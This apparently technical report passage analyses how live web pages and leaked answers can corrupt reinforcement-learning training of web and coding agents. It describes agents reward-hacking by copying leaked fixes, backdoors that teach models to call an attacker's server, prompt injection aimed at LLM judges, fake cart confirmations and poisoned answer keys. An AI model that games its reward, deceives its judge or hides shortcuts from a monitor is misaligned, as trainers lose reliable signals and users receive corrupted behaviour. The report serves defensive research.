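A training run would probably leave more traces than an evaluation because it attempts each task many times. If some of the shops in OpenWebRL's tasks created pages from the agents' queries, and a search engine indexed those pages before the run ended, later rollouts could find the guesses of earlier ones. Resetting the browser after every attempt would not prevent this.

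### Why leaks matter more in training

When an agent copies a leaked answer during training, the reward reinforces the steps that led to it, whereas in a test copying raises the score without changing the model. The copied answer also raises the average reward of the agent's group, which lowers the advantage of the attempts that solved the task honestly. Training would therefore probably teach agents to look for leaks.

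For coding agents, the Qwen Team observed this. It had already deleted the parts of each repository's history that came after the bug, and had disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. Some agents still found solutions online. In 4.3% of training rollouts, the agent retrieved the original fix or something similar, and 72.3% of these passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all rollouts. Searching the repository's cleaned history was much more common, at 21.1%, but only 56.6% of those rollouts passed. Cleaning seems to have removed the advantage of looking there. (The comparison doesn't show how much the online solutions helped, since bugs with well-known fixes may also be easier.)

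The stronger evidence is a comparison of two training runs. One used only the tests as reward. In the other, a monitor read the whole rollout and penalised signs of a shortcut, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. The team then tested both models on three benchmarks based on real bugs.

| Benchmark | Rollouts with a shortcut, no monitor | Rollouts with a shortcut, monitor | Solved without a shortcut, no monitor | Solved without a shortcut, monitor |
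|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 51.5% | 2.1% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 31.2% | 1.6% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30.6% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 1.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

During the run without a monitor, a growing share of successes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of tasks the model solved without shortcuts fell sharply, even though it could still pass many tests. The reward therefore still looked good while the model got worse at fixing bugs.

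The same monitor both penalised and counted shortcuts, so the model trained with it might have learned to hide them. The overall pass rates make this less likely, because a model that only hid its shortcuts should have kept the passes it got from them. The average pass rate, including passes that used a shortcut, was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it.

Other coding projects had the same problem. In one of Avalon-M1's training environments, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from fetching material over the network. Zarov and colleagues train teams of up to nine agents that share a message board and receive the same advantage, so if one agent copies a solution, the update also reinforces its teammates' actions. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents recovered fixes from the repository's history and copied finished code from folders left by an earlier installation.

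Trainers have several ways to reduce such leaks. *One to More, More to One* (2026) recommends deleting later versions, links to the original repository and leftover fragments of its history. It keeps the labels of earlier versions because some projects need them to build. Before training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used agents to look for ways to cheat in each environment. During training, another model checked some groups of attempts. If it confirmed that an agent had relied on a leaked answer, the software set the reward for that attempt to zero before comparing the group. Cheating was detected in fewer than 2% of attempts, which could still be several hundred in each batch of about 25,000.

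None of these leaks involved an attacker, and the training evidence comes from code. The idea that agents would also learn to follow the traces of other agents is an inference. A wrong guess on a shop's query page would not earn reward, so training should reinforce reading such pages only if they often help.

An attacker could publish a page that helps an agent earn reward during training. DeepResearcher's reward depends on a stored reference answer, so a page that listed the training questions with correct answers would be very useful to the agent, which might learn to look for similar pages. The attacker could keep the page accurate during training and add false information later, when the finished agent returned with a user's question.

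## How a hostile page changes what the agent learns

A hostile page can change an agent in training by making some of the agent's actions earn more reward than others. The agent never learns to reproduce the page, because the loss covers only the words the agent wrote. The conditions for this change are derived from the update rule, not from experiments, and the figures in the shop example are invented. The closest thing to a test is in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), where models learned to rely on a server that an attacker ran.

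### One page, from content to update

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop in the sofa task wants agents to start free trials of the shop's paid membership. The owner changes the results page so that visitors can sort by price only after starting a trial. The user asked only for a sofa, so starting a trial is an unwanted action.

The training software runs the task eight times, which is a common number, though OpenWebRL uses five. In two attempts the agent starts the trial, sorts the sofas and puts the right one in the cart. In the other six it ignores the trial, can't sort, and picks the wrong sofa or runs out of steps. The judge checks only whether the right sofa is in the cart, so two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0. The judge is correct here, although a page can also deceive it.

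The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes everything the agent wrote in the two successful rollouts more likely, including the click that started the trial. The effects of pointless detours normally cancel out over many rollouts, but the owner has arranged the page so that the effect of this click doesn't.

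The agent is slightly more likely to start a trial on its next visit. A trainer who checks the logs sees that the page loads, the sofa is correct and the reward is rising.

Despite the mask, the agent can also be trained on the page's own words if it repeats them. OpenWebRL's agent relies on its notes to remember earlier pages, so it has reason to write down what it reads. If it copies a shop's slogan into its notes and the attempt succeeds, the update makes it more likely to write that slogan again. Yang and colleagues' loss also gives every turn the same weight, however long the rollout is, so if a page gets the agent to repeat an action in several turns, that action counts several times in the update from one rollout.

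### When an unwanted action gains ground

Let p be the probability that the agent takes the unwanted action on this page. Let s₁ be the probability that an attempt succeeds after the action, and s₀ the probability that it succeeds otherwise. The average reward is then p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, and reinforcement learning moves the model in the direction that raises it. If z stands for the model's inclination towards the action, measured as log-odds, the average reward changes with z at the rate

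p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

Only the last factor can be negative. On average, the update reinforces the action if s₁ is greater than s₀ and weakens it if s₁ is smaller. If the two are equal, the update has no effect on average, although chance can still strengthen or weaken the action slightly in any single update.

The attacker can therefore make the unwanted path succeed more often or the honest path succeed less often. Suppose agents succeed 60% of the time at an ordinary shop. If a shop's owner breaks sorting for visitors without a trial and their success rate drops to 10%, agents that start a trial have a 50-point advantage, even though they do no better than at any other shop. Breaking the honest path is probably easier, since the attacker doesn't have to help the agent.

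An attacker may not need access to the page with the correct answer. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) left that page in place and added reworded copies of a false claim to the collection that search agents were querying. The agents reached the correct page in 53% to 72% of rollouts with one copy, but in 20% to 31% with eight, because the copies filled the top results and the agents stopped searching early.

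When rewards are 0 or 1, comparing attempts within a group still favors the action with the higher success rate. An attempt gets a higher advantage if it succeeds than if it fails, whatever the other seven attempts do, so the action that succeeds more often has the higher average advantage. WebGym's simpler update, which learns only from successes, favors the same action. This rule is less exact for graded rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that dividing by the spread of the group's rewards can bias the average advantage when outcomes are partly random. The rule is also only approximate for OpenWebRL, which adds a third reward value of −1 for malformed output.

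In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a more general version from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For any fixed property of a model's outputs, the change in its average level after an update equals the covariance between the property and the factor by which the update changed each output's probability. If that factor increases linearly with the reward, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀). The property can therefore become more common without causing success, as long as it occurs more often in successful rollouts than in the others.

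To test the equation, they trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model did not learn to follow wrong hints. When they were right half the time, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. Two of three runs did so at 75%, and two of three at 90%.

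Without hints, the same model learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly, so doing the arithmetic would have earned more reward than following a hint that is right half the time. But each update favors whichever approach earns more at the model's current skill, and an untrained model calculates badly. A hostile page may therefore have the most influence early in training, when the agent's own attempts at the task still often fail.

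### How much one attempt counts

With k successes among G attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula for the advantage simplifies to

- √((G − k)/k) for each success
- −√(k/(G − k)) for each failure

For groups of eight, this gives the following values.

| Successes among 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
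| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

(Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) does, which makes these values about 6% smaller.)

A successful attempt gets the most weight in training when it is the only success in its group, because the group's average reward is then low and a reward of 1 is far above it. This is useful in mathematics, where a lone success often contains a rare piece of good reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that results within a group can also vary because of factors unrelated to reasoning. On a hostile page, the lone success may be the attempt that clicked the attacker's button.

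A group as a whole affects training most when half its attempts succeed, as the last column shows and as *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) also derives. An attacker who wants the most effect from a fixed number of visits would therefore aim for a success rate of about half, rather than make success as rare as possible. If the agent still rarely takes the action the attacker wants, the attacker can't choose that rate, but the large weight on lone successes makes up for part of the disadvantage.

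The size of the reward difference does not affect the advantages either. *EchoSpec* proves this for groups in which some attempts decline to answer and receive a reward of 0, while the rest answer wrongly and receive a penalty. The advantages are the same however small the penalty is. If a page changes one attempt's graded reward even slightly, and the other attempts in the group all have equal rewards, dividing by the spread makes that attempt's advantage as large as it would be after a big change.

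### Why discarding uniform groups doesn't remove the attacker

OpenWebRL discards groups of attempts that all earn the same reward. This removes pages on which the agent always fails, such as broken sites and bot traps, and pages on which it always succeeds. A page that rewards one behaviour more than another stays, because it produces groups with mixed rewards. Yang and colleagues value the rule because it concentrates training on tasks that the agent can solve but doesn't yet solve reliably, and a hostile page with mixed results looks the same as such a task.

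The page's share of the training signal even rises. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run in which 69% of the recorded groups had no effect because all four attempts in the group received the same reward. Suppose 1% of all groups come from a hostile page and all of these have unequal rewards, while 69% of the remaining groups have equal rewards. The page then supplies 3.2% of the groups that change the model.

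In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in several models by adding about 200 tasks of their own to the training set. They chose tasks on which other models' attempts had the most varied results. Without this selection, the backdoor worked 16 to 19 percentage points less often on three tests.

Some trainers may still want to use the uniform groups. *Gradient Starvation* proposes giving every success +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group, which raised accuracy by 45 points in its tests with small groups. On the live web, this would let pages where the agent always fails influence training again, because the update would make whatever the agent did there less likely, including sensible behaviour.

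### Actions the agent never tries

An update can reinforce an action only if the agent takes it in at least one attempt. If the agent takes an action with probability p in each attempt, the probability that it does so at least once in a group of eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 77% for p = 0.17, 8% for p = 0.01, and 0.08% for p = 0.0001.

How much this protects the agent depends on how often the agent returns to the site. A site that appears in ten of OpenWebRL's tasks gets roughly 245 rollouts. If the agent starts a trial on 1% of visits, the probability that it does so at least once in those rollouts is 91%. At 0.1% the probability is 22%, and at 0.01% it is 2.4%. The site's owner can raise the rate by changing the page's design, for example by putting the trial button where the agent expects the sorting menu. Getting an agent to hand over a password is much harder if the agent practically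 never does so.

Even after the agent first tries the action, the action's probability p grows slowly. The factor p(1 − p) is about 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%, so an action can stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. Growth slows again once the agent takes the action nearly every time, because few attempts without it remain for comparison.

This also works against honest behaviour. A model that nearly always follows the hint rarely samples a proper calculation, so the update draws on little evidence that calculating would earn more reward. That may be why, in some of Soubki and colleagues' runs, the final model followed nearly every wrong hint.

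### An attacker's server that gave correct answers

Lai and colleagues observed this slow start and sudden rise. They first trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on demonstrations that included a few poisoned examples. In these, the model sent the user's question to the attacker's server and used the reply in its answer. After this stage, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions with an honest reward. Because the server returned correct answers, this training rewarded the models for contacting it.

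With Qwen3-8B, the measured rate of server calls stayed at 0% for 144 training steps and approached 100% by step 300. Calls earned a higher advantage than other responses from about step 80, before they became common, which fits the derivation. (Only calls that happen can have an advantage, so a few early calls presumably occurred that the measured rate doesn't show.) In another run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the call rate rose from 2% to 97%, which puts s₀ at roughly 0.44 and s₁ close to 1.

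Consistent with the exploration limit, 600 steps of the same training did not increase the calls when the researchers started from a model that had seen a smaller share of poisoned examples.

Lai and colleagues used the server's replies to plant opinions in the model, even though those replies were excluded from the loss, as web pages are in OpenWebRL. Along with the correct answer, the server sent a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and an instruction to copy it. The copy was part of the model's own output, so the update reinforced it together with the correct answer, although the recommendation earned no reward. On 103 questions about 3D printers that were not in the training data, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the brand the model had previously recommended most fell from 64% to 21%.

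When insecure code replaced the recommendation, the share of insecure answers to new coding questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers in which the model did not contact the server. The share stayed at 2% in a run without the poisoned demonstrations. For another model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, the share changed much less, by about 10 percentage points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, which it called an apparent attempt to make it advertise. It still learned to send its questions to the server on about 98% of training prompts. Safety training had taught the model to recognise suspicious text, but calling a helpful server produced no such text.

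The attacker in this experiment had more access than a website owner, because they used poisoned demonstrations to teach the model to contact the server. The attack also required the training environment to allow outside connections, which live-web training does by definition. The experiment did not test whether a page's design could replace the poisoned demonstrations, but the design would only have to make the agent contact the server occasionally.

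### What can spread beyond the attacker's page

An attacker gains little from an agent that misbehaves only on the page where it trained. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a formula for how an update on one task changes behaviour on another. The change in a rollout's probability on the other task is proportional to its existing probability. It also depends on the advantages of the training rollouts, each weighted by how strongly the model links that rollout to the one on the other task. A behaviour therefore spreads to pages that the model treats as similar and where it already sometimes behaves that way.

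A *general bad habit*, such as accepting every free trial, can spread to many similar pages. But the agent also trains on those pages, which may discourage the habit. Suppose the hostile shop supplies 0.73% of the rollouts that affect the model, the agent always succeeds there if it accepts the trial and always fails if it doesn't, and it is equally likely to accept a trial everywhere. Training then strengthens the habit on average only if the habit lowers the success rate at other shops by less than about 0.7 percentage points. A habit that gets in the way of the task would lower it by more. One that the judge doesn't detect, such as accepting a trial while buying the right sofa, may not lower it at all, so training at other shops wouldn't discourage it.

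Such habits can arise without an attacker. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, standard training rewarded only correct answers, so the agent got nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting that the evidence was missing. A guess sometimes earned a reward, so s₁ was above s₀ for guessing. Within 100 steps, the agent went from declining to answer 47% of unanswerable questions to declining between 3% and 14%.

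Varied training may favour general habits over site-specific tricks. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, finds that a general strategy can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. By this logic, someone who controls a script on thousands of sites could teach an agent a general habit much more easily than the owner of one online shop could.

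A *site-specific preference*, such as favouring one shop or brand, takes less to teach. Few clean tasks involve the choice, so clean training does little to counteract it. The preference spreads beyond the site if the model links it to a name that also appears elsewhere and later users ask questions that the name could answer. The 3D printer brand met both conditions. A preference for a particular button on the shop's results page would probably not affect behaviour elsewhere.

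For a *triggered backdoor*, the action must earn reward on pages with a recognisable feature, such as a certain badge, but not on similar pages without it. Clean websites already provide the pages without the badge, so the attacker doesn't have to make them. To use the backdoor later, the attacker must be able to place the badge on other pages, perhaps in an advertisement. When Lai and colleagues tied the server calls to a trigger phrase, Qwen3-8B's call rate on new questions rose from about 1% to 30% with the phrase and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the phrase and 7% without.

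Guo and colleagues needed no poisoned demonstrations for their backdoor, but they wrote the tasks themselves, including the instructions. Training also went through their 200 tasks five times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of about 8,000 poisoned attempts. By comparison, the small site gets 245 rollouts, and one of the most popular sites might get about 1,350.

*Degraded training* requires the page to penalize useful behavior. A shop could make attempts fail whenever the agent opens a product's details to check them. If most attempts succeed and only the one that checks fails, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) observed that failures become rarer but carry larger negative advantages as a model improves, so this kind of sabotage could do the most damage late in training. For the damage to spread, the agent must check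 products similarly at other shops, and the hostile page's effect must outweigh that of all the shops where checking helps. A page that makes attempts succeed at random is less effective because it adds noise without consistently favoring any behavior.

### What weakens the effect

*Clean tasks* dilute the attack only if they bear on the same behaviour. A thousand mathematics problems give the agent almost no evidence about free trials, whereas a thousand honest shops that offer them give it plenty. For Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues compared training on the 200 poisoned tasks alone with training on the same tasks plus 8,000 clean mathematics problems. With the trigger present, the backdoored model produced harmful answers 66.5% of the time after training on the poisoned tasks alone and 67.1% with the mathematics problems added, compared with 13.9% before training. The number of poisoned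 tasks mattered, but their share of the data hardly did. A trainer who adds unrelated tasks therefore shouldn't expect them to remove a backdoor.

*Clipping* limits how fast training can raise a token's probability. If every update stopped exactly at OpenWebRL's limit of a 28% increase, a token would need about 16 updates to go from 1% to 50%. In practice an update can overshoot, because clipping removes the incentive to exceed the limit but doesn't prevent it. The limit affects rare actions most, since 28% of a small probability is very little. But it resets with each new batch of rollouts, so it slows a steady rise in probability without stopping it.

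A *penalty for drifting* from the starting model can hold an action back permanently. If the trainer subtracts such a penalty with strength β from the reward, using the usual measure of distance between two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best attainable odds of the action are

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^((s₁ − s₀)/β)

where p₀ is the action's probability before training. Take β = 0.04, the value Lai and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B, and an action that starts at 1%. If it raises the success rate by 10 points, the penalty holds it at about 11%. If it raises the success rate by 50 points, the action ends above 99.9%. The penalty thus restrains small temptations and hardly affects large ones. Group-relative advantages weaken it further, because dividing 0-or-1 rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, at least doubles the gap. OpenWebRL has no such penalty, since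 Yang and colleagues left it out to keep the training focused on task success.

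## When page content decides the reward

In the free-trial example, the judge's verdicts were correct. But a page can also affect the verdict, because in most live-web training the pages are the main evidence of whether the agent succeeded.

Coding tasks come with tests that run on the trainer's own machine, but tasks on someone else's website rarely have a fixed check. The trainer can't query an online shop's database to see what is in the cart, and a stored answer goes out of date when the shop changes its prices. Many tasks also have more than one acceptable answer. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes a WebArena task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the name itself. The fixed rules of five benchmarks recognised only 55.9%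 of the rollouts that experts had labelled successful.

### What the judge reads

OpenWebRL's judge receives five kinds of input, and a website can put content into most of them.

| Input | Who produces it | What the website can put there |
|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Trainer | Nothing |
| Tool calls | Agent | Nothing directly, but the agent may type text it has read |
| Feedback messages | Trainer's software | Labels of buttons and fields, page addresses, the text a field contains after typing |
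| Three recent screenshots | Trainer's browser | Everything visible on the page |
| Final answer | Agent | Facts and phrases the agent copied from the page |

Because the screenshots take precedence over the record, the website supplies the evidence that counts most. The feedback messages cover the whole rollout, so a button's label can still reach the judge after the screenshot of that button is gone.

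Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compare two other common judges in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. WebVoyager's judge doesn't read the full record of actions, and WebJudge doesn't read the final answer. Both rely on screenshots.

The next three cases are hypothetical. They follow from how trainers compute rewards, not from reported attacks.

### A page shows a false confirmation

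Suppose the shop has two "Add to cart" buttons, one of which also signs the visitor up for a newsletter. Neither button adds anything to the cart. Clicking the newsletter button displays a message that the sofa is in the cart and a 1 on the cart icon, while clicking the ordinary button displays an error.

The agent clicks the newsletter button in two of five attempts, gets the confirmation and reports the task as done. The judge gives these two attempts a reward of 1 because they show the right sofa, a matching click and a confirmation. The other three get 0. The update therefore makes the newsletter click more likely, although the cart was empty in all five attempts.

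A model judge that sees only a screenshot can be fooled by a fake message saying that an item was added to the cart. Exact match to a stored answer avoids this problem because the grade depends only on whether the agent's answer matches, but it can't grade a task whose result is an item in a cart. A check of the shop's own records would find the empty cart if someone other than the owner, such as the supplier of an embedded script, had faked the message. If the shop's owner is the attacker, the owner can fake the records too.

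*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to stored records helps a verifier on phones and desktop computers that the researchers control. The verifier can query files and databases as well as look at the screen. The researchers compared it with a judge that uses the same underlying model but makes a single assessment of the recorded observations. The share of failed attempts that passed as successes fell from 15.4% with the judge to 7.7% with the verifier on Android tasks, from 27.9% to 13.9% on desktop tasks, and from 24.8% to 5.4% on tasks with scientific software. Part of the improvement came from the verifier declining to decide in 18% to 30% of cases, which counted as failures. On a live website, the corresponding files are on the owner's server, where the trainer can't query them.

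### A page contains text addressed to the judge

A page can also contain text saying that the agent has completed the task. This is prompt injection against the judge, and it can work even if the agent ignores the text. The text has to appear in one of the last three screenshots or in page content quoted in the feedback messages, such as a button's label.

If the text appeared in all five attempts and fooled the judge every time, every attempt would earn 1 and OpenWebRL would discard the group. The attacker would therefore show the text only after the agent takes the action they want to teach. Suppose 40% of attempts really succeed, whether or not the agent takes that action. If the text makes the judge pass just 10% of the failures, the share of attempts judged successful after the action rises to 46%, which still gives the action a small advantage. If the judge passes 55% of the failures,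 the share rises to 73%.

Page text can also cause honest attempts to be scored as failures. OpenWebRL's software counts a verdict it can't parse as a failure, so the attacker only has to make the judge reply in the wrong format. Exact match and checks of stored records don't have either problem, because no model reads the page to set the reward.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested prompt injection on five models acting as judges, with 200 cases per model across four tasks. The most effective attack, which searched automatically for wording that worked, reached a success rate of 73.8%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that appears to describe the same experiment, gives this figure for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. It also reports that, on every model, a simple command worked better than one of the more elaborate attacks.

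Attacks developed on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so an attacker could practise on a model they can download. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests a committee of different models as a defence, since their errors are less likely to coincide. At these transfer rates, an attack might still often fool a committee of open models.

Stronger models resist prompt injection much better. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), models wrote compliance documents from source material that contained injected instructions. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 55.8% against GPT-4o (WebGym's judge), and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Direct attempts to override Claude's instructions never worked, so the successful attacks must have been of other types. A judge also has to read untrusted text without obeying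 it, though the study didn't test models as judges.

Text can still be harmful when it appears in a screenshot. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) found that models that process images can follow instructions they read in an image. Success depended on whether the model could read the text and whether its safety training led it to refuse. None of these experiments tested an attack on a judge during live-web training, so success rates there could be quite different.

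### A false fact is also in the answer key

DeepResearcher uses stored reference answers, so there is no model judge to deceive, but a reference answer can itself be wrong if its source was altered. For example, someone could change a small company's founding year on a page that anyone can edit. A person or program collecting training questions could then read the page and store the wrong year as the correct answer.

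In some training attempts, the agent finds the edited page, gives the wrong year and earns full reward. When it instead finds the right year in an official register, it earns nothing, so it learns to prefer the edited page to the register.

Exact match offers no protection here because it only compares the answer with the reference. A model judge given the same reference makes the same mistake, and one without a reference may accept the wrong year because it appears in the screenshot. A check of the website's records also confirms the wrong year if the records contain it. An answer key from an independent source would prevent the error.

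If the trainer stores the answers in advance, the attacker has to edit the page before someone collects the questions. Otherwise the stored year is correct, and an agent that repeats the false one gets no credit. If a judge relies on current screenshots instead, later edits can still affect the reward.

### How often judges are wrong on ordinary pages

Judges also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. For *AgentRewardBench*, six experts labelled 1,302 rollouts by agents built on four models. A second annotator checked some of the rollouts and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 model judges. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so at least 30% of the rollouts each judge accepted were failures.

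Rosset and colleagues compared WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with their own Universal Verifier on two sets of rollouts. In-house experts labelled 140 rollouts, and outside annotators labelled 106 from Online-Mind2Web. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the in-house set.

| Judge | Model | Failures accepted as successes | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
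| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With a stronger model, the older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the rollout, then checks all the screenshots for evidence on each criterion. It still rejects nearly a third of real successes.

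These errors also affect published test scores. WebVoyager's judge accepted 74.6% of the rollouts of Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, while the Universal Verifier accepted 37.9%. The Universal Verifier is too strict, so the true rate is probably between the two. OpenWebRL's 74.1% on WebVoyager also comes from a GPT-4o judge and may be much too high.

The Universal Verifier separately checks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as enrolling in a service. If this check caught the free trial, attempts that started it would count as failures, and training would discourage starting it. But such actions are hard to detect reliably. When Lù and colleagues used a GPT-4o mini judge to flag unintended side effects, only about 7% of its flags were correct.

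All of these studies used rollouts on ordinary pages, so they don't show how often the judges would accept a page designed to deceive them.

### How training exploits a weak judge

A judge's errors don't all affect training in the same way. Suppose the judge accepts a share f of failures and rejects a share m of successes. An action that really succeeds with probability s then earns an average reward of

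f + (1 − m − f)s

If f and m are the same for every action, the errors only shrink the differences in reward between actions. With f = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the difference in reward is 60% of the difference in real success, so the better action still earns more.

This changes when the judge accepts failures more often after one action than after another. Suppose a careful search succeeds half the time and, with these error rates, earns an average reward of 0.40. A shortcut succeeds only 20% of the time, but the judge accepts half of its failures, so it earns 0.54. Training then favours the shortcut. An attacker can design a page to create this situation, but it can also arise by accident.

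In one run, Yang and colleagues used an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B to judge the agent, and training reward rose as test success fell. The agent had learned behaviour that this judge accepted even though the task had failed. No one had altered the websites to deceive the judge.

The researchers also trained an 8B judge on 12,500 rollouts to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning and verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other rollouts from different stages of training. An agent trained with this judge solved 68.3% of test tasks on average, compared with 68.4% for the one trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so a small judge can be good enough for training on ordinary websites.

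But the 89.8% measures agreement with another model. The same judge had a precision of 72.8% against the experts' labels in *AgentRewardBench*. Yang and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because those rollouts lack most of the feedback messages the judge normally receives. The judge was trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts, so it probably learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes, and the same page may well deceive both models.

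### Judges that don't look at the page

One possible defence is to show the judge only the agent's actions. A list of clicks and coordinates contains no text from the website, but the judge can't tell from it whether a filter worked or which sofa is in the cart. To make the list understandable, the trainer has to add button labels or the agent's explanations, and the page influences both.

Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o mini judge with the final screenshot and without any view of the final page. Without the view, its precision fell from 64.5% to 60.7%, and the share of successes it recognised fell from 78.3% to 73.9%. These losses are modest, but a judge that can't see the page has to rely on the agent's account of it. In one rollout, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one,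 and a judge accepted this. A page that misleads the agent can therefore mislead the judge too. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judge removes this route, but *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the share of real successes that judges recognised then fell by up to 13 percentage points.

Another option is to replace the screenshot with structured data, such as the *accessibility tree*, a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and headings that browsers build for screen readers. The browser builds this outline from the site's own code, so it still contains whatever text the owner put there. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) used text in this outline to make an agent click on an advertisement. The paper targeted an agent, but a judge that reads the outline receives the same text.

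A trainer who controls the site's database can read it directly and avoid page text altogether, as with the rebuilt websites in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026). A program that checks the database can still be wrong. When Sun and colleagues had a model write a checking program for each Android task, the programs accepted 16.9% of failed attempts, slightly more than the judge that assessed only the recording. Some of the programs looked for the result in the wrong place.

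Even a correct program checks only what its author thought of, so it could miss a free trial that the agent started while doing the task.

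## What reinforcement learning theory says about poisoned environments

Researchers worked out the mathematics of poisoned training environments several years before developers trained language models on live websites. Their results concern much simpler agents, but they show which changes to an environment can teach an agent an attacker's chosen behaviour and when a given kind of change cannot.

### The attacker's problem

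The theory describes an environment as a *Markov decision process*, which has states (for a web agent, roughly the pages it can be on) and actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and ρ(π) is its average reward per step over a long run.

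Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who wants an agent to adopt a target policy π†. The attacker knows the original rewards R̄ and looks for the smallest change that makes π† the best policy by a margin ε:

minimise ‖R̂ − R̄‖ₚ, subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π

The hats mark the poisoned environment. With p = 1, the attack's size is the sum of all the changes, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single change. An attacker who changes transitions minimises the same measure of P̂ − P̄, where the change for each state and action is the sum of the differences over all possible next states. Keeping the changes small is meant to make the attack hard to notice.

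With 100 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies to compare. The researchers proved that it is enough to compare π† with the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. For 100 states, their software found a reward attack in under a second and an approximate transition attack in 157 seconds.

### Why rewards are easier to poison than transitions

A reward attack always exists, because the attacker can lower the reward for each unwanted action until that action is worse than the target. The amount needed for action a in state s is

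χ(s, a) = max(0, (ρ(π†{s;a}) − ρ(π†) + ε) / μ(s))

Here π†{s;a} is the target policy with action a swapped in at state s, and μ(s) is the share of time this altered policy spends in s. The numerator is what the agent would gain from the swap, plus the margin. The cost of the cheapest reward attack then lies between two bounds:

(α/2) · ‖χ‖∞ ≤ ‖R̂ − R̄‖ₚ ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs.

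Changing transitions doesn't always work. For example, if every state and action gives the same reward, it doesn't matter where an action leads. Rakhsha and colleagues constructed an attack that makes unwanted actions lead to the state with the lowest value under the target policy. They proved that it works if the target action's immediate reward, plus the difference in value between its usual next state and that lowest-value state, exceeds the unwanted action's immediate reward by enough. Unwanted actions that are already worse by the required margin don't have to meet this condition. In a simulation with four states, reward attacks always succeeded, though they needed larger changes as the margin grew. Transition attacks became infeasible once the margin exceeded 0.85.

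An attacker may also change both. In a longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the same researchers give each kind of change a price, Cᵣ for rewards and Cₚ for transitions. Redirecting an action from a good state to the worst one is then the cheaper method when

γ · Cᵣ · (V(good) − V(worst)) > 2Cₚ

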